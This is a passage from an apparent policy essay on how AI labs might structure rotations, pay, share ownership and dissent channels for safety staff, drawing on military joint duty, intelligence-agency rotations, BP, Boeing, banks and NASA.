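The promotion figures in GAO's 2002 report show an improvement between the early years and the later ones. They begin in 1988, after the act had passed, so they can't show how joint officers fared before it. The table counts promotion groups, such as the Navy's candidates for captain in a single year.

| Officers | Compared with | Groups that met the target, 1988–1994 | Groups that met the target, 1995–2001 |
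|---|---|---:|---:|
| Joint Staff | Service headquarters | 43 of 68 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Joint specialists | Service headquarters | 26 of 52 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Other joint posts | All officers in the service | 41 of 82 (50%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

If joint officers were exactly as likely to be promoted as the officers in the comparison, chance alone would put them behind in about half the groups, so a result of 50% doesn't necessarily mean failure. The early figures therefore suggest that joint specialists and officers in other joint posts did roughly as well as their comparison groups, and the later figures suggest that they did better.

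Luck can't explain the Navy's record, though. Its officers in other joint posts missed the target for promotion to captain in all 14 years. If each year had been a coin toss, the chance of missing all 14 would have been about one in 16,000. The Army met the same target twice, the Marine Corps six times and the Air Force ten times. The Navy may have sent weaker officers to these posts, or its promotion boards may have valued the work less. Either way, the law hadn't fully changed which careers the Navy rewarded.

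The requirement for generals and admirals had a clearer effect. In 1995, 51% of the officers selected for those ranks had joint experience, and by 1999 the figure was 80%. It then declined, and in 2001 one in four still needed a waiver to be promoted. Between 1989 and 2001, the Pentagon approved 185 "good of the service" waivers, covering 11% of promotions to these ranks. It approved 25 in 1995 and three in 1999. In 2000, the Secretary of Defense capped these waivers at 10% of promotions, but most of the fall in waivers had already happened, so the cap can't have caused it. More officers had probably had time to complete a joint tour by then.

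Between 1995 and 2000, the Marine Corps used these waivers for 19% of its promotions to brigadier general, the Army for 17%, and the Navy for 13% of its promotions to the equivalent rank. The Air Force used one waiver in the whole period. All four services worked under the same law, so the difference must have come mostly from how they managed careers and how hard they pressed for exceptions.

### A target that reduced the number of specialists

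Pentagon officials told GAO that they had been selective in designating joint specialists because the law set such a high promotion-rate target for the group. By 2002, about 2,700 officers met the conditions for the title but didn't have it.

For example, suppose 100 officers qualify, and the service expects to promote 80% of the strongest 60 and 40% of the other 40. The target is the promotion rate of officers at its headquarters, which is 75%. If the service designates all 100, their promotion rate will be 64% and it will miss the target. If it designates only the strongest 60, their rate will be 80% and it will meet the target, even though it promotes the same people in both cases.

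The shortage made other parts of the law harder to comply with. The Pentagon had to name at least 800 critical posts and fill them with joint specialists unless it granted a waiver. In 2001 specialists held only 331 of the 808 posts it had named. Officials said the most common reason for a waiver was that the commander thought somebody without the title was best for the job, so the title may not have been a very good guide to who could do the work.

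In December 2001, Congress lowered the target for three years by comparing joint specialists with all officers instead of headquarters staff. The Pentagon then began to designate the 2,700. The later wording of the U.S. Code (*10 USC 662*) keeps the comparison with all officers. At about the same time, Congress tightened another part of the law, requiring most officers promoted to general or admiral after September 2007 to complete joint education as well. Of the 124 officers promoted to those ranks in 2001, 58 wouldn't have qualified under that rule.

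A lab that sets a target promotion rate for people who have worked in both teams should count everyone who did the work. If managers decide who counts, they can meet the target by counting fewer people.

GAO's main criticism was that the Pentagon had never worked out how many joint specialists it needed, so nobody could tell whether it had too few or too many. The Pentagon replied that legal quotas prevented it from planning properly. RAND's *Framing a Strategic Approach for Joint Officer Management*, a study for the Pentagon's personnel office, set out a more strategic approach. According to Federal News Network, RAND also recommended, more practically, that the Pentagon specify what joint education has to teach and ask senior joint leaders which skills their staff need.

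### The intelligence agencies' version

From 2000, staff at American intelligence agencies could apply for posts in other agencies, but promotion didn't depend on it. Many thought taking such a post would harm their careers, because the people who could promote them worked in their own agency. In *Creating a True Culture of Collaboration Through Civilian Joint Duty*, Hayden, McConnell and colleagues (2024) say the scheme failed because work in another agency wasn't required for promotion. Their account needs some caution, since all four held senior posts in the intelligence agencies and helped to build the scheme that replaced it.

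The 2004 law that created the post of Director of National Intelligence required him to make service in more than one agency, known as joint duty, a condition of promotion to posts he chose. His office, ODNI, did so in 2007. Under its *ICPG 601.1*, employees needed at least 12 months of joint duty and a leadership course to rise above GS-15, the highest grade below the senior executives.

The agencies had agreed to the idea but still controlled their own staff. An agency first had to offer a vacancy. Other agencies then held internal competitions to nominate volunteers, and the agency with the vacancy chose among them. One agency head called this "post and pray". The agencies wanted to keep their best people, and most civilians, unlike military officers, couldn't be ordered to move. Lab staff can't be ordered to move either, and they can usually find another job more easily.

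The agencies also disagreed with ODNI about what should count. ODNI wanted to credit only work that really took someone outside their agency, while the agencies tried to have as many of their own internal posts as possible count. The agencies had an obvious motive, because if their staff could qualify in internal posts, they would not have to give up anyone to other agencies.

Hayden and colleagues describe one much better attempt. In late 2008 senior managers from the agencies met at a CIA conference centre and showed each other their lists of likely future leaders. They marked those who still needed joint duty and traded them, so each agency got strong people in return for those it gave up. They did this only once, and the scheme gradually went back to relying more on volunteers. By 2017 several agency heads, particularly those in unpopular places or with especially difficult missions,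 had complained about the quality of their applicants.

As that complaint shows, a promotion requirement makes people look for a qualifying tour but gives them no reason to choose a difficult one if an easy one earns the same credit.

GAO's *Intelligence Community Personnel* (2012) found that agency officials generally liked the scheme, citing better collaboration, wider networks and useful skills that people brought back to their own agencies. All the agencies took part except the Coast Guard, which was waiting for a study of its workforce. The post responsible for that study was vacant.

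But nobody had measured whether the scheme made the agencies work together better. ODNI collected figures on how many people had earned credit and how often they won promotion, but had no goals to compare them with. Agencies disagreed about whether the main purpose was collaboration or career development. The programme office had five chiefs in three years, and the data it required from agencies tended to change with each new chief. ODNI had also waived the required courses. The best evidence that joint duty improved cooperation is therefore the impressions of officials who had seen it, many of whom were responsible for running it.

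### Box-ticking, short tours and lost expertise

The most common objection to such a rule is that people will do the minimum to qualify. Hayden and colleagues complained that the intelligence scheme had become a "square-filling exercise". Military officers told the GAO in 2002 that the joint specialist title mattered only for future generals and admirals. Many avoided the title because they feared the Pentagon would keep sending them to joint posts and their own service would then forget them.

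The same officers mostly considered a joint post a good experience, and about half of all mid-grade officers had held one. GAO surveyed 557 people in joint posts but didn't choose them at random, so the answers may not be typical. Still, people can take a post because they need the credit and then find it useful. The objection is stronger where the host team gives visitors little to do.

In 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, made "joint warfighting ability" one of the criteria for promoting officers and noncommissioned officers, according to Task & Purpose's *Hegseth directs ‘joint warfighting ability’ be considered for officer, NCO promotions* (2026). A promotion board that judges ability can avoid rewarding someone who learned little on a joint tour, but ability is harder to verify than the dates of the tour. A lab could use both tests by requiring candidates to spend time in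 the other team and asking what they changed there.

Short tours make box-ticking more likely, because visitors, like reviewers on one-year terms, spend much of their time learning the work. Officers in joint posts reported a steep learning curve even when they felt well prepared. Host managers are also unlikely to give an important test to someone who will leave before it is finished.

The longer a tour lasts, the more expertise the home team loses. A researcher who studies how models represent ideas internally may need years to become good at it, and the field may change a lot while she is away. If the lab requires joint duty for every senior post, it may lose her to a competitor that doesn't. Losing her could harm safety more than her year with a training team would help it.

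The armed forces and the intelligence agencies both made exceptions for such people. But exceptions can defeat the rule, because nearly every manager has somebody the project supposedly can't spare. In 1995, almost half of new generals and admirals were promoted without joint experience, so an ambitious officer could reasonably expect to do the same.

### Reviewers who hope to join the team they review

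A rule that moves people between teams creates a more serious problem for staff who judge finished models. A tester who hopes to join a training team next year may not want to delay the launch of that team's model this year. Regulators who hope to work in the industry they supervise have a similar conflict of interest.

But the tester also has a reason to be thorough. The training lead will want someone who understands models well, and she can show that she does by finding a fault everybody else missed. If she finds nothing, he learns little about her ability.

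Suppose the training lead makes the appointment and she has a 30% chance of getting the job. Reporting a serious fault would raise that chance by 10 percentage points because it shows her skill, but lower it by 15 because the training lead dislikes the delay. Her chance would fall to 25%, so she has a reason to keep quiet. If the coordinator makes the appointment instead, the delay might lower her chance by only 2 points, and reporting the fault would raise it to 38%. She might even exaggerate faults to look clever. Whether the move makes her lenient or strict depends heavily on who makes the appointment and whether that person can tell a good finding from a bad one.

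Engineers who visit the testers are a clearer danger because they soon return to the people they might offend, as advisory group members on short terms do. An engineer from one training project can safely help to test another project's model, but she shouldn't judge her own project's. If the two projects compete for the same chips, she may have a reason to be too harsh on the other project's model, so somebody who belongs to neither project should make the final judgement.

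### How many people a lab would have to move

Suppose a lab has 800 technical staff and promotes 20 people a year to senior posts. It wants three qualified candidates for each post, so it needs a pool of 60 people who have worked in both teams. Each year it promotes 20 of them and six of the other 40 (15%) leave the lab, so another 26 people have to qualify to keep the pool at 60.

If tours last 12 months, 26 people, or 3.25% of the technical staff, are away from their home teams at any time. The table shows how this number changes under different versions of the rule.

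| Version of the rule | People who must qualify each year | People away at any time | Share of technical staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12-month tours | 26 | 26 | 3.25% |
| 6-month tours | 26 | 13 | 1.6% |
| 24-month tours | 26 | 52 | 6.5% |
| 42-month tours, as for most officers originally | 26 | 91 | 11.4% |
| 12-month tours, two candidates per post | 23 | 23 | 2.9% |
| 12-month tours, 60 promotions a year | 78 | 78 | 9.75% |

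Tour length and the number of promotions matter most. Choosing between two candidates instead of three saves only three tours a year, because the lab mostly has to replace people who have been promoted.

People on tour still work for the lab, so the real loss is smaller than these percentages. If each of the 26 needs three months to learn the other team's work and another three to catch up after returning, the lab loses 156 months of work a year, equivalent to 13 full-time people or about 1.6% of its technical staff. Each move causes the same loss however long the tour lasts, which is an argument against very short tours.

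The first year is harder because, to fill the pool within that year, the lab would have to send 60 people at once, or 7.5% of its staff, and could promote nobody new until they finished. If it announces the rule three years ahead, it needs to send only about 24 people a year, even if 15% of those who have qualified leave each year. The lab can also give credit to people who have already worked on both sides. When the intelligence agencies introduced their rule, many of the most senior staff and their likely successors already had experience in another agency, which Hayden and colleagues call sheer good luck.

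The two teams are rarely the same size, so an equal rate of exchange can fill the smaller one with visitors. If 100 of the 800 people work on safety and both teams send the same share of their staff, about 23 capability engineers will be with the safety team at any time, while only three safety researchers will be with the capability teams. Visitors will then make up nearly a fifth of the people working on safety. They bring useful knowledge of how the lab trains models, but most will return to managers who want launches on time, and the permanent safety staff will spend much of their time teaching them. The lab could limit these problems by spreading tours among testing, monitoring, product safeguards and applied alignment work, and by keeping visitors out of the unit that gives the final judgement.

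### Choices in designing the rule

The lab first has to choose which posts require experience in both teams. The obvious ones are those whose holders decide on training plans, allocate chips, manage tests or approve launches, because they have to weigh both teams' needs. If the lab also required this experience for junior promotions, it would have to move many more people, most of whom would never make such decisions.

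Twelve months in the other team is a reasonable minimum for most labs. If a model takes about nine months from plan to release, a visitor can follow one model through and still have time to learn. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Civilian Joint Duty Program Implementation Guidance* (2025) recommended tours of 24 to 36 months but gave credit after 12. It also let people combine shorter periods of at least 90 days. Labs should be wary of allowing this, because someone who makes four three-month visits could spend almost all of that time settling in.

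The lab can decide which work counts by asking who sets the person's tasks. An engineer who spends a year building cyberattack tests for the head of testing has worked in the safety team, but attending the team's weekly meeting isn't enough. ODNI's rules similarly gave no credit for internal posts that involved only regular contact with other agencies or managing a mixed team, although they did accept a degree from the agencies' own university. Embedded safety staff are a borderline case. A safety researcher should probably qualify if she takes her tasks from the training lead for a year, but she shouldn't if she only visits the project twice a week. The neutral coordinator could keep the list of qualifying posts, since the team heads will want to add their own.

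The host manager should write the visitor's review, because a home manager can't see the work and may care little about it. ODNI's rules required the host to set objectives and write the evaluation in the home agency's format, so that a promotion panel could compare it with other evaluations. The rules also gave credit only for satisfactory work. In a lab, the panel should give the host's review the same weight as any other year's. Otherwise a visitor could do just enough to pass and save her effort for the year she returned.

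People will avoid joint duty if they expect to lose their place in their home team. Under ODNI's rules, the home agency had to give a returning employee a job of at least equal grade and begin discussing it at least 180 days before the tour ended. If the agency hadn't offered a job by 90 days before the end, the employee could ask ODNI for help. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had planned people's returns since at least 2012, according to GAO. A lab can go further and name the project an engineer will return to before she leaves, though after a year that project may no longer exist. The lab should also let her home team fill her position while she is away, for instance with a visitor from the other team. Some intelligence agencies struggled because they had no money to replace the people they sent away.

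Specialists need a way to reach senior pay without becoming managers. The lab could promote an outstanding researcher to a senior technical grade without joint duty, but still require it before she leads a training project or a testing team. ODNI exempted posts that needed rare skills and reviewed each exemption every year. Exempting a post is safer than exempting a person, because it is harder to invent a post that needs rare skills than to make an exception for a favourite.

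Waivers cover the remaining cases, such as a sudden vacancy with no qualified candidate. ODNI granted them only if nobody else was qualified and leaving the post to someone else would harm the agency's mission. A waiver didn't count as joint duty, so the person who got one still had to complete it before another promotion. In a lab with 20 senior promotions a year, a 10% cap would allow two waivers. The manager who wants the candidate shouldn't approve the waiver, and the lab should record why the candidate hadn't already done a tour.

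A minimum participation rate can help in the early years, but the lab has to count only people who actually move. ODNI told each agency to send out at least 3% of its eligible staff who hadn't yet earned credit. But its rules counted everyone an agency nominated for a post, so an agency could meet the target with nominees who were never selected.

Finally, reviewers who judge finished models should complete their joint duty before they join the review unit, so that they don't need a job in a training team to earn their next promotion. If a reviewer later moves to a training team anyway, she should stop reviewing that team's models as soon as she applies for the job or begins to discuss it. In a lab with four projects, she can still review the other three. Anyone who joins the review unit from a training team should not review the models she helped to build. This restriction may last a year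 or more if the team keeps releasing new versions of the same model.

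## Setting goals, pay and performance reviews

An engineer's goals and bonus affect her choices every week, including after the effect of joint duty wears off in a year or two. If her quarterly goals cover only the training run, she has little reason to spend an afternoon on the testers' tools, even if she once worked alongside them. A lab therefore has to decide what to rate each group on, who writes the ratings, and how much pay should depend on launches or the company's value.

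### What staff in technology companies say about their goals

Researchers have mostly studied this question under the name "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described leaders who resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some said colleagues had chosen other projects because those had more resources.

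For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova et al. (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Interviewees most commonly said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Those in product teams often had to express their results in clicks or new users, which don't measure the harm they prevented.

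Companies have since created more official roles for this work. Deng and colleagues also cite recent studies in which some people's performance targets include documenting a model's behaviour well, and these targets keep them doing a laborious job. But staff in other studies feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. A lab that sets such a target should also check whether anybody used the documents to make a decision.

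For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 US product managers, who decide what their teams work on. One described the pressure to launch by saying, "I want to get promoted, but I can't because I can't ship this thing". The same manager thought it disastrous to stop people from launching without telling them how to proceed. A reviewer who holds back a model's release should therefore say which result would change her mind.

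Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product jobs, of whom 37% said a lack of incentives made it hard to use AI responsibly, but 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" meant. Respondents whose employers offered clear incentives more often reported expensive steps such as audits. Incentives were not clearly linked to whether people protected private data, which they can do alone and cheaply. The survey can't show that incentives caused the audits, because a company that cares about safety may pay for both. Only about half the respondents were product managers, and a fifth worked in IT.

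None of this is direct evidence about frontier labs. Deng and colleagues mostly reviewed studies of older kinds of AI, and they call for research on labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Frontier labs also employ people whose whole job is safety, unlike the volunteers of 2019. The findings probably apply best to capability engineers whose goals don't include safety.

### What to rate each group on

A goal such as "contribute to safety" would leave an engineer as unsure as most people in that survey. A lab can instead give capability staff a few safety goals that they control and others can check. For example, it could require a training lead to give the testers a working version of the model and its logs ten days before testing starts. The lab shouldn't rate her on whether the model passes, because she would then gain from easier tests.

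Safety staff need goals that fit their jobs. Embedded staff can take credit for faults they found and helped to fix. A researcher who studies how models represent ideas may go two years without producing anything useful for a launch, so her manager should ask experts in her field about the quality of her work.

Reviewers who judge finished models are the hardest to rate. Suppose a reviewer reported 20 faults last year, engineers could reproduce 18 of them, and users later found one serious fault that she had missed. Her manager learns more from the 18 reproduced faults and the missed one than from the total of 20. But one missed fault may be bad luck, and a reviewer who tested a sound model carefully will have no faults to report. The manager therefore has to read each reviewer's work and judge whether she looked in the right places.

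One possible arrangement for a lab with both embedded staff and separate reviewers is:

| Role | Main goals | Who writes the rating | Bonus that depends on a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training lead | A better model, timely handovers, quick answers to alarms | Her research manager, using the testers' record of handovers | Partly |
| Embedded safety staff | Faults found and fixed during training | A safety manager, after hearing from the training lead | Only as part of a team bonus that also counts those faults |
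| Long-term safety researcher | Quality of the research | A safety research manager, with advice from other experts | No |
| Reviewer of finished models | Thorough tests and findings that prove correct | The head of the review unit | No |

In many companies, managers meet to compare performance ratings across teams, and a rating can change there after an employee's manager has written it. An executive who is angry about a delayed launch could use that meeting to argue for a lower rating for a safety reviewer. A lab can prevent this by rating its safety reviewers in a separate meeting that the launch executive doesn't attend. The training lead can still report facts, such as a test that started late because the reviewer wasn't ready.

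### Two ways to combine schedule and safety

Many companies turn such goals into a bonus by scoring each one and combining the scores. Suppose a lab scores a capability team from 0 to 1 on schedule and on safety. It could give schedule 80% of the weight and safety 20%:

bonus = 0.8 × schedule + 0.2 × safety

Alternatively, it could multiply the scores:

bonus = schedule × safety

A team that meets its schedule and scores half on safety gets 90% of its bonus under the first formula (0.8 + 0.1) and 50% under the second. If its safety score is zero, the first formula still pays 80% and the second pays nothing.

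Suppose the team finds a serious fault just before the launch. It can report the fault and launch anyway (if the lab allows that), take a month to fix it, or keep quiet.

| What the team does | Schedule score | Safety score | Weighted bonus | Multiplied bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reports the fault and launches on time | 1 | 0.5 | 90% | 50% |
| Reports the fault and fixes it first | 0.6 | 1 | 68% | 60% |
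| Hides the fault and launches on time | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Under the weighted formula, an honest team earns more by launching with the fault than by fixing it, because a poor safety score reduces pay less than missing the date does. Multiplying the scores reverses this, so that fixing the fault pays 60% and launching with it pays 50%.

But multiplying also makes it more profitable to hide the fault. The best honest choice pays 90% of the full bonus under the weighted formula and 60% under the multiplied one. For someone with a full bonus of $100,000, hiding the fault therefore gains $10,000 under the weighted formula and $40,000 under the multiplied one. The multiplied formula also stops rewarding good work after a disaster early in the year, because a team whose safety score is already zero can't earn any bonus in the remaining months.

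A lab can reduce the gain from hiding faults by not counting the time a team spends repairing a fault it reported itself. A team that fixes the fault then scores 1 on both measures and gets its full bonus under either formula. However, a team that is running late could report a trivial fault to gain time, so a reviewer should confirm that the fault justifies the delay. Someone outside the team should also calculate the safety score, because if the score depends on the team's own incident reports, people lose money for each report they write.

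### BP after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. That September, BP announced a new Safety and Operational Risk function. According to HR Magazine's *BP to link health and safety to reward following Macondo 'incident'*, it would report directly to the incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, and could intervene in all of BP's technical activities. Process Engineering's *New BP boss moves to tackle disaster-prone performance* (2010) adds that the function would have its own experts in exploration projects and refineries. These experts would both make sure that staff followed common standards and audit whether staff had done so, which meant the function would partly be checking its own work.

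Dudley changed bonuses within weeks. Insurance Journal (2010) quotes an October e-mail in which he told staff that BP would base its operating businesses' last-quarter bonuses only on safety, compliance and the management of operational risk. In Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011), he said he didn't want anybody to have to weigh performance against safety. A bonus based only on safety removes that choice, but it also gives staff a strong reason to hide an incident.

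BP also withheld 2010 bonuses from Tony Hayward, its former chief executive, and from its former head of exploration and production, according to SBS's *BP blocks bonuses for executives*. Two other directors received bonuses because their own units had met targets, but Fox Business' *BP denies bonuses to top executives after spill* reported that their bonuses were about 90% smaller than the year before.

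In 2011, BP missed its targets for underlying profit and cash costs but still paid its executives bonuses because they had met the other criteria, which included safety and rebuilding trust. HuffPost's *BP Boss Bob Dudley Gets More Than Half Million Pound Bonus* reports that Dudley was one of the executives who received a bonus. This shows that BP gave real weight to goals other than profit. Such goals can also be easy to meet, since part of the evidence that trust had recovered came from surveys.

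BP later tied part of its directors' pay to safety over a longer period. Under a plan for 2013 to 2015, described in a notice to investors, directors had to take a third of their annual bonus in shares, which BP matched one for one. They received the shares only to the extent that the board's pay committee was satisfied with three years of safety and environmental performance. A director with a £900,000 bonus had at least £600,000 of shares at stake. The committee used its own judgement, which made the result harder to game but also made it easier for the committee to be lenient.

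BP reported in its pay review for 2014 that safety had influenced directors' pay as strongly as cash flow had. Over three years, two of its safety measures had improved by more than 15% and another by more than 60%.

Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that the bonuses worked. BP had changed its safety organisation, its leaders and its pay around the same time. It was also selling $30 billion of assets to help pay for the spill, and a company with fewer oilfields and refineries will usually have fewer incidents. The people whose pay depended on the figures also had some control over what got reported. Even a real fall in common incidents is weak evidence about the chance of another blowout. A lab would face the same problem if it paid bonuses for fewer monitoring alarms, because it could record fewer small breaches and still miss a serious one.

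### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Boeing's reforms address a problem closer to that of an embedded safety tester. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, paid by the company, approve designs and inspect aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 Boeing moved all its engineers into one reporting line under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2020 it gave itself the right to take back bonuses from executives who broke a safety-related rule, or who negligently supervised someone who did, if the violation could seriously harm the company, its customers or the public. In 2021 it separated the unit that does work on the FAA's behalf from the design engineers and the business divisions.

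Congress ordered a review of these reforms. An expert panel held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) is among the most detailed accounts of how managers can keep their influence over pay when a reporting line changes on paper.

The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities to interfere with or retaliate against staff doing the FAA's work. But managers could still do both through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing lays off temporarily. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's annual audit of the engineers' work for the FAA involved their company supervisor, who also had authority over their pay and career. Managers who decided on pay,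 promotion and discipline could have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report.

A few months after a lab changes its safety staff's reporting line, it can check for the same problem by asking each tester who set her last rating, who proposed her pay rise and who could select her for redundancy. If any tester names a training manager, the lab hasn't finished the change.

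Boeing also gave safety little weight in executives' annual bonuses. In 2022, product safety made up a third of an operational score that carried 15% of the weight. Boeing awarded 116% of the target bonus that year, and safety contributed 5 of those 116 points. Leaving individual ratings aside, an executive with a $1 million target bonus would have lost about $50,000 if product safety had scored zero. For long-term awards, Boeing required executives to complete safety training, which shows only that they attended. The panel finished before Boeing published its 2023 figures, so the weight may have risen since.

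The panel couldn't judge whether the changes to the certification unit had worked, because Boeing gave it no measures of their effect. The panel's own evidence came mostly from interviews, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees beforehand. In its September 2024 statement, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one.

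### Independent pay, deferral and clawback in banks

Banks faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. A trader could earn a large bonus on one year's profit and leave before the losses appeared, and a risk officer who shared in that profit had a reason not to stop him. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, adopted the principle that banks should pay risk and control staff independently of the business those staff oversee.

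The principle still allows a bonus, as long as it depends on the risk officer's own work. At a lab, a reviewer could receive extra pay for an unusually good test, provided the training executive neither funds nor approves the payment. The lab should also set the budget for these bonuses before the year's launches, because if the budget grows with revenue from new models, each reviewer still gains when models go out on time.

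Deferral and clawback are meant mainly for people who take the risks. With deferral, the company holds back part of a bonus for several years and can cancel it if the work turns out badly. With clawback, it demands the return of money it has already paid. Suppose a training lead earns a $200,000 bonus for a launch and the lab holds back half for 18 months. If investigators find after a year that she hid a serious fault, she loses the deferred $100,000, and the lab could claw back the $100,000 it has already paid her.

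If any serious fault cancels the bonus, a lead who discovers one in her own model six months after launch can keep $100,000 by saying nothing. A better policy cancels the bonus for hiding a fault or breaking a rule, and lets people who report their own mistakes keep it. Boeing's clawback rule is roughly like this, since it depends on misconduct or negligence. Few lab employees would accept unlimited clawback anyway, because they can easily find work at a competitor.

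It is hard to tell whether the pay rules made banks safer, because regulators also made banks hold more capital against losses after the crisis. The case for paying control staff independently therefore depends more on its logic, which is the same in a lab, than on measured results.

### Whether safety staff should hold shares

Frontier labs state salaries in many job advertisements but publish very little about how they decide bonuses and promotions. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), senior technical experts in leading AI companies' European offices can earn salaries of $241,000 to $422,000, and some roles pay more than $724,000, excluding shares. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, pays $126,000 to $175,000 for senior technical roles. These figures don't show how delaying a launch affects anyone's bonus or promotion. *When Does Regulation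 by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues, plausibly but without measurements, that managers at frontier labs probably have incentives to put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety.

Shares may well be the largest part of a researcher's pay, and there are good reasons to give safety staff the same shares as everyone else. Engineers may be more willing to show unfinished results to a tester who also loses money when a launch is delayed. A lab that paid its safety staff noticeably less would struggle to hire good ones, and people would come to see safety work as second-class.

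But a reviewer who owns shares in the lab can lose money each time she objects to a launch. How much she loses depends partly on when she can sell. Suppose she owns $2 million of shares and can sell them next month. Delaying a launch would temporarily lower the price by 3%, costing her $60,000. Launching the model would carry a 20% chance of an accident within three years that would lower the price by 30%. Her average loss from that risk would be 6%, or $120,000. She can avoid that loss by selling before any accident, so she is $60,000 better off if she approves the launch.

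If she has to keep the shares for three years, the price will probably have recovered from a short delay by the time she can sell, while approving the model will have cost her $120,000 on average. A long holding period therefore makes her more careful about harm that would hurt the company, but not about harm to other people that never affects the share price. It also works badly if she thinks a delay would let a competitor take the lab's customers for good.

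A lab could avoid the problem by paying reviewers the value of the shares in cash, or in a fund that follows the whole stock market. It shouldn't use a fund of AI companies, because a reviewer who owned shares in competitors could gain from delaying her own employer's model. If six reviewers would each have received $500,000 in shares a year, replacing the shares would cost $3 million a year, which a large lab can easily afford. Anthropic already applies this principle to its trustees, who hold no shares in the company.

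The main objection is that reviewers would miss the gains if the lab grew quickly. If its shares tripled, an engineer's $500,000 in shares would become $1.5 million while the reviewer still had roughly what the lab had paid her, and she might ask to move to another team. The lab could offer higher pay or normal share grants when she leaves the unit. But it shouldn't promise to make up the missed gains afterwards, because that would give her the same stake in the share price as owning shares.

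People who join the review unit from elsewhere in the lab will often own lab shares already. When they join, the lab can buy the shares back or let them exchange the shares for the market fund. If neither is possible, for instance because a private company restricts sales, they should at least be unable to sell until the models they judged have been in use for a long time.

Embedded safety staff and long-term researchers can keep ordinary shares, since they don't give the final judgement on a launch. A lab that uses embedded staff as its only reviewers must either give them shares and accept that they lose money by objecting, or withhold the shares and make them the only people on the project without a stake in its success.

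## Protecting the careers of people who object

A reviewer who owns no shares in her lab can still lose her job, a promotion or a good project because she stopped a launch. Most people who expect this won't use their authority to stop one. Suppose three testers who can each halt a launch notice the same fault. If each has an 80% chance of speaking up, independently of the others, the chance that all three stay silent is less than 1%. If the lab then dismisses someone who delayed a launch, and each tester's chance of speaking up falls to 20%, the chance that all three stay silent rises to 51%, even though their authority hasn't changed.

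A manager can have a similar effect without dismissing anyone. He can lower the tester's rating for "judgement", move her to a low-priority project, or stop inviting her to the meetings where engineers discuss the next model. If she misses those meetings, she also loses the information she needs to object well. If the lab can cancel shares she has already earned, it can put pressure on her even after she resigns.

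All of these things also happen for ordinary reasons. Projects end, meetings get too big, and some people who object do their jobs poorly. A rule against retaliation is therefore hard to enforce unless the lab has a record of who objected, when, and how managers treated that person before and after.

### NASA's formal dissent procedure

Under NASA's Formal Dissent procedure, anyone, however junior, can challenge a decision that they think is bad for the agency and important enough for senior managers to review (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, 2023). Under an earlier version, described in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, staff who heard a decision could agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a dissent.

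At NASA, an engineer takes her dissent to the technical authority, which is independent of her project. The two sides agree on a description of the dispute, and then each sets out the risks it sees and exactly where it disagrees with the other. According to the agency, both sides present the case together to the next level of management, and managers at least two levels above the original decision hear about it. If the engineer isn't satisfied, she can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator, who runs the agency.

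Presenting the case jointly makes it harder for a manager to weaken an objection when passing it up the hierarchy. The engineers' warning about Columbia was weakened this way before it reached the mission managers.

The technical authority also has to look for people who may disagree and help them settle the matter without a formal dissent. If that fails, it makes sure the data are ready in time, the dissenter gets fair treatment and somebody documents the outcome. A junior engineer with a good argument but little experience of senior meetings probably needs this help most.

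The procedure has gaps that a lab should fill. Hyde and colleagues call for a timely decision but set no deadline. They state that NASA doesn't permit retribution, but they don't describe any later check on the dissenter's career. They also call continued disagreement after the process ends "churn". A project has to move on at some point, but an engineer who keeps raising a real danger could easily get a reputation as a nuisance.

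NASA's record also shows that a written procedure doesn't remove fear. People who doubted Starliner still found it very hard to argue with the optimists. Flying reported that more than 280 current and former employees sent NASA's leadership a letter of formal dissent in July 2025, complaining that fear was silencing staff. They were objecting to White House policy, which an engineering procedure can hardly settle, so the letter is weak evidence about how NASA handles technical disputes.

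### Settling objections instead of collecting them

A channel can also fail because nobody has to act on what it receives. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from channels that have to resolve it. The paper recommends the second kind for a government-run AI project, partly because agencies tend to use that kind for technical disputes. This reason also applies to labs, where most safety disputes are technical.

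Hastings-Woodhouse's main example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three people reviews an employee's objection. The panel members should understand the subject and ideally work outside the employee's chain of managers. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened despite formal bans. A surrogate will do less to protect an employee's anonymity in a lab where only a few people could have known about the fault.

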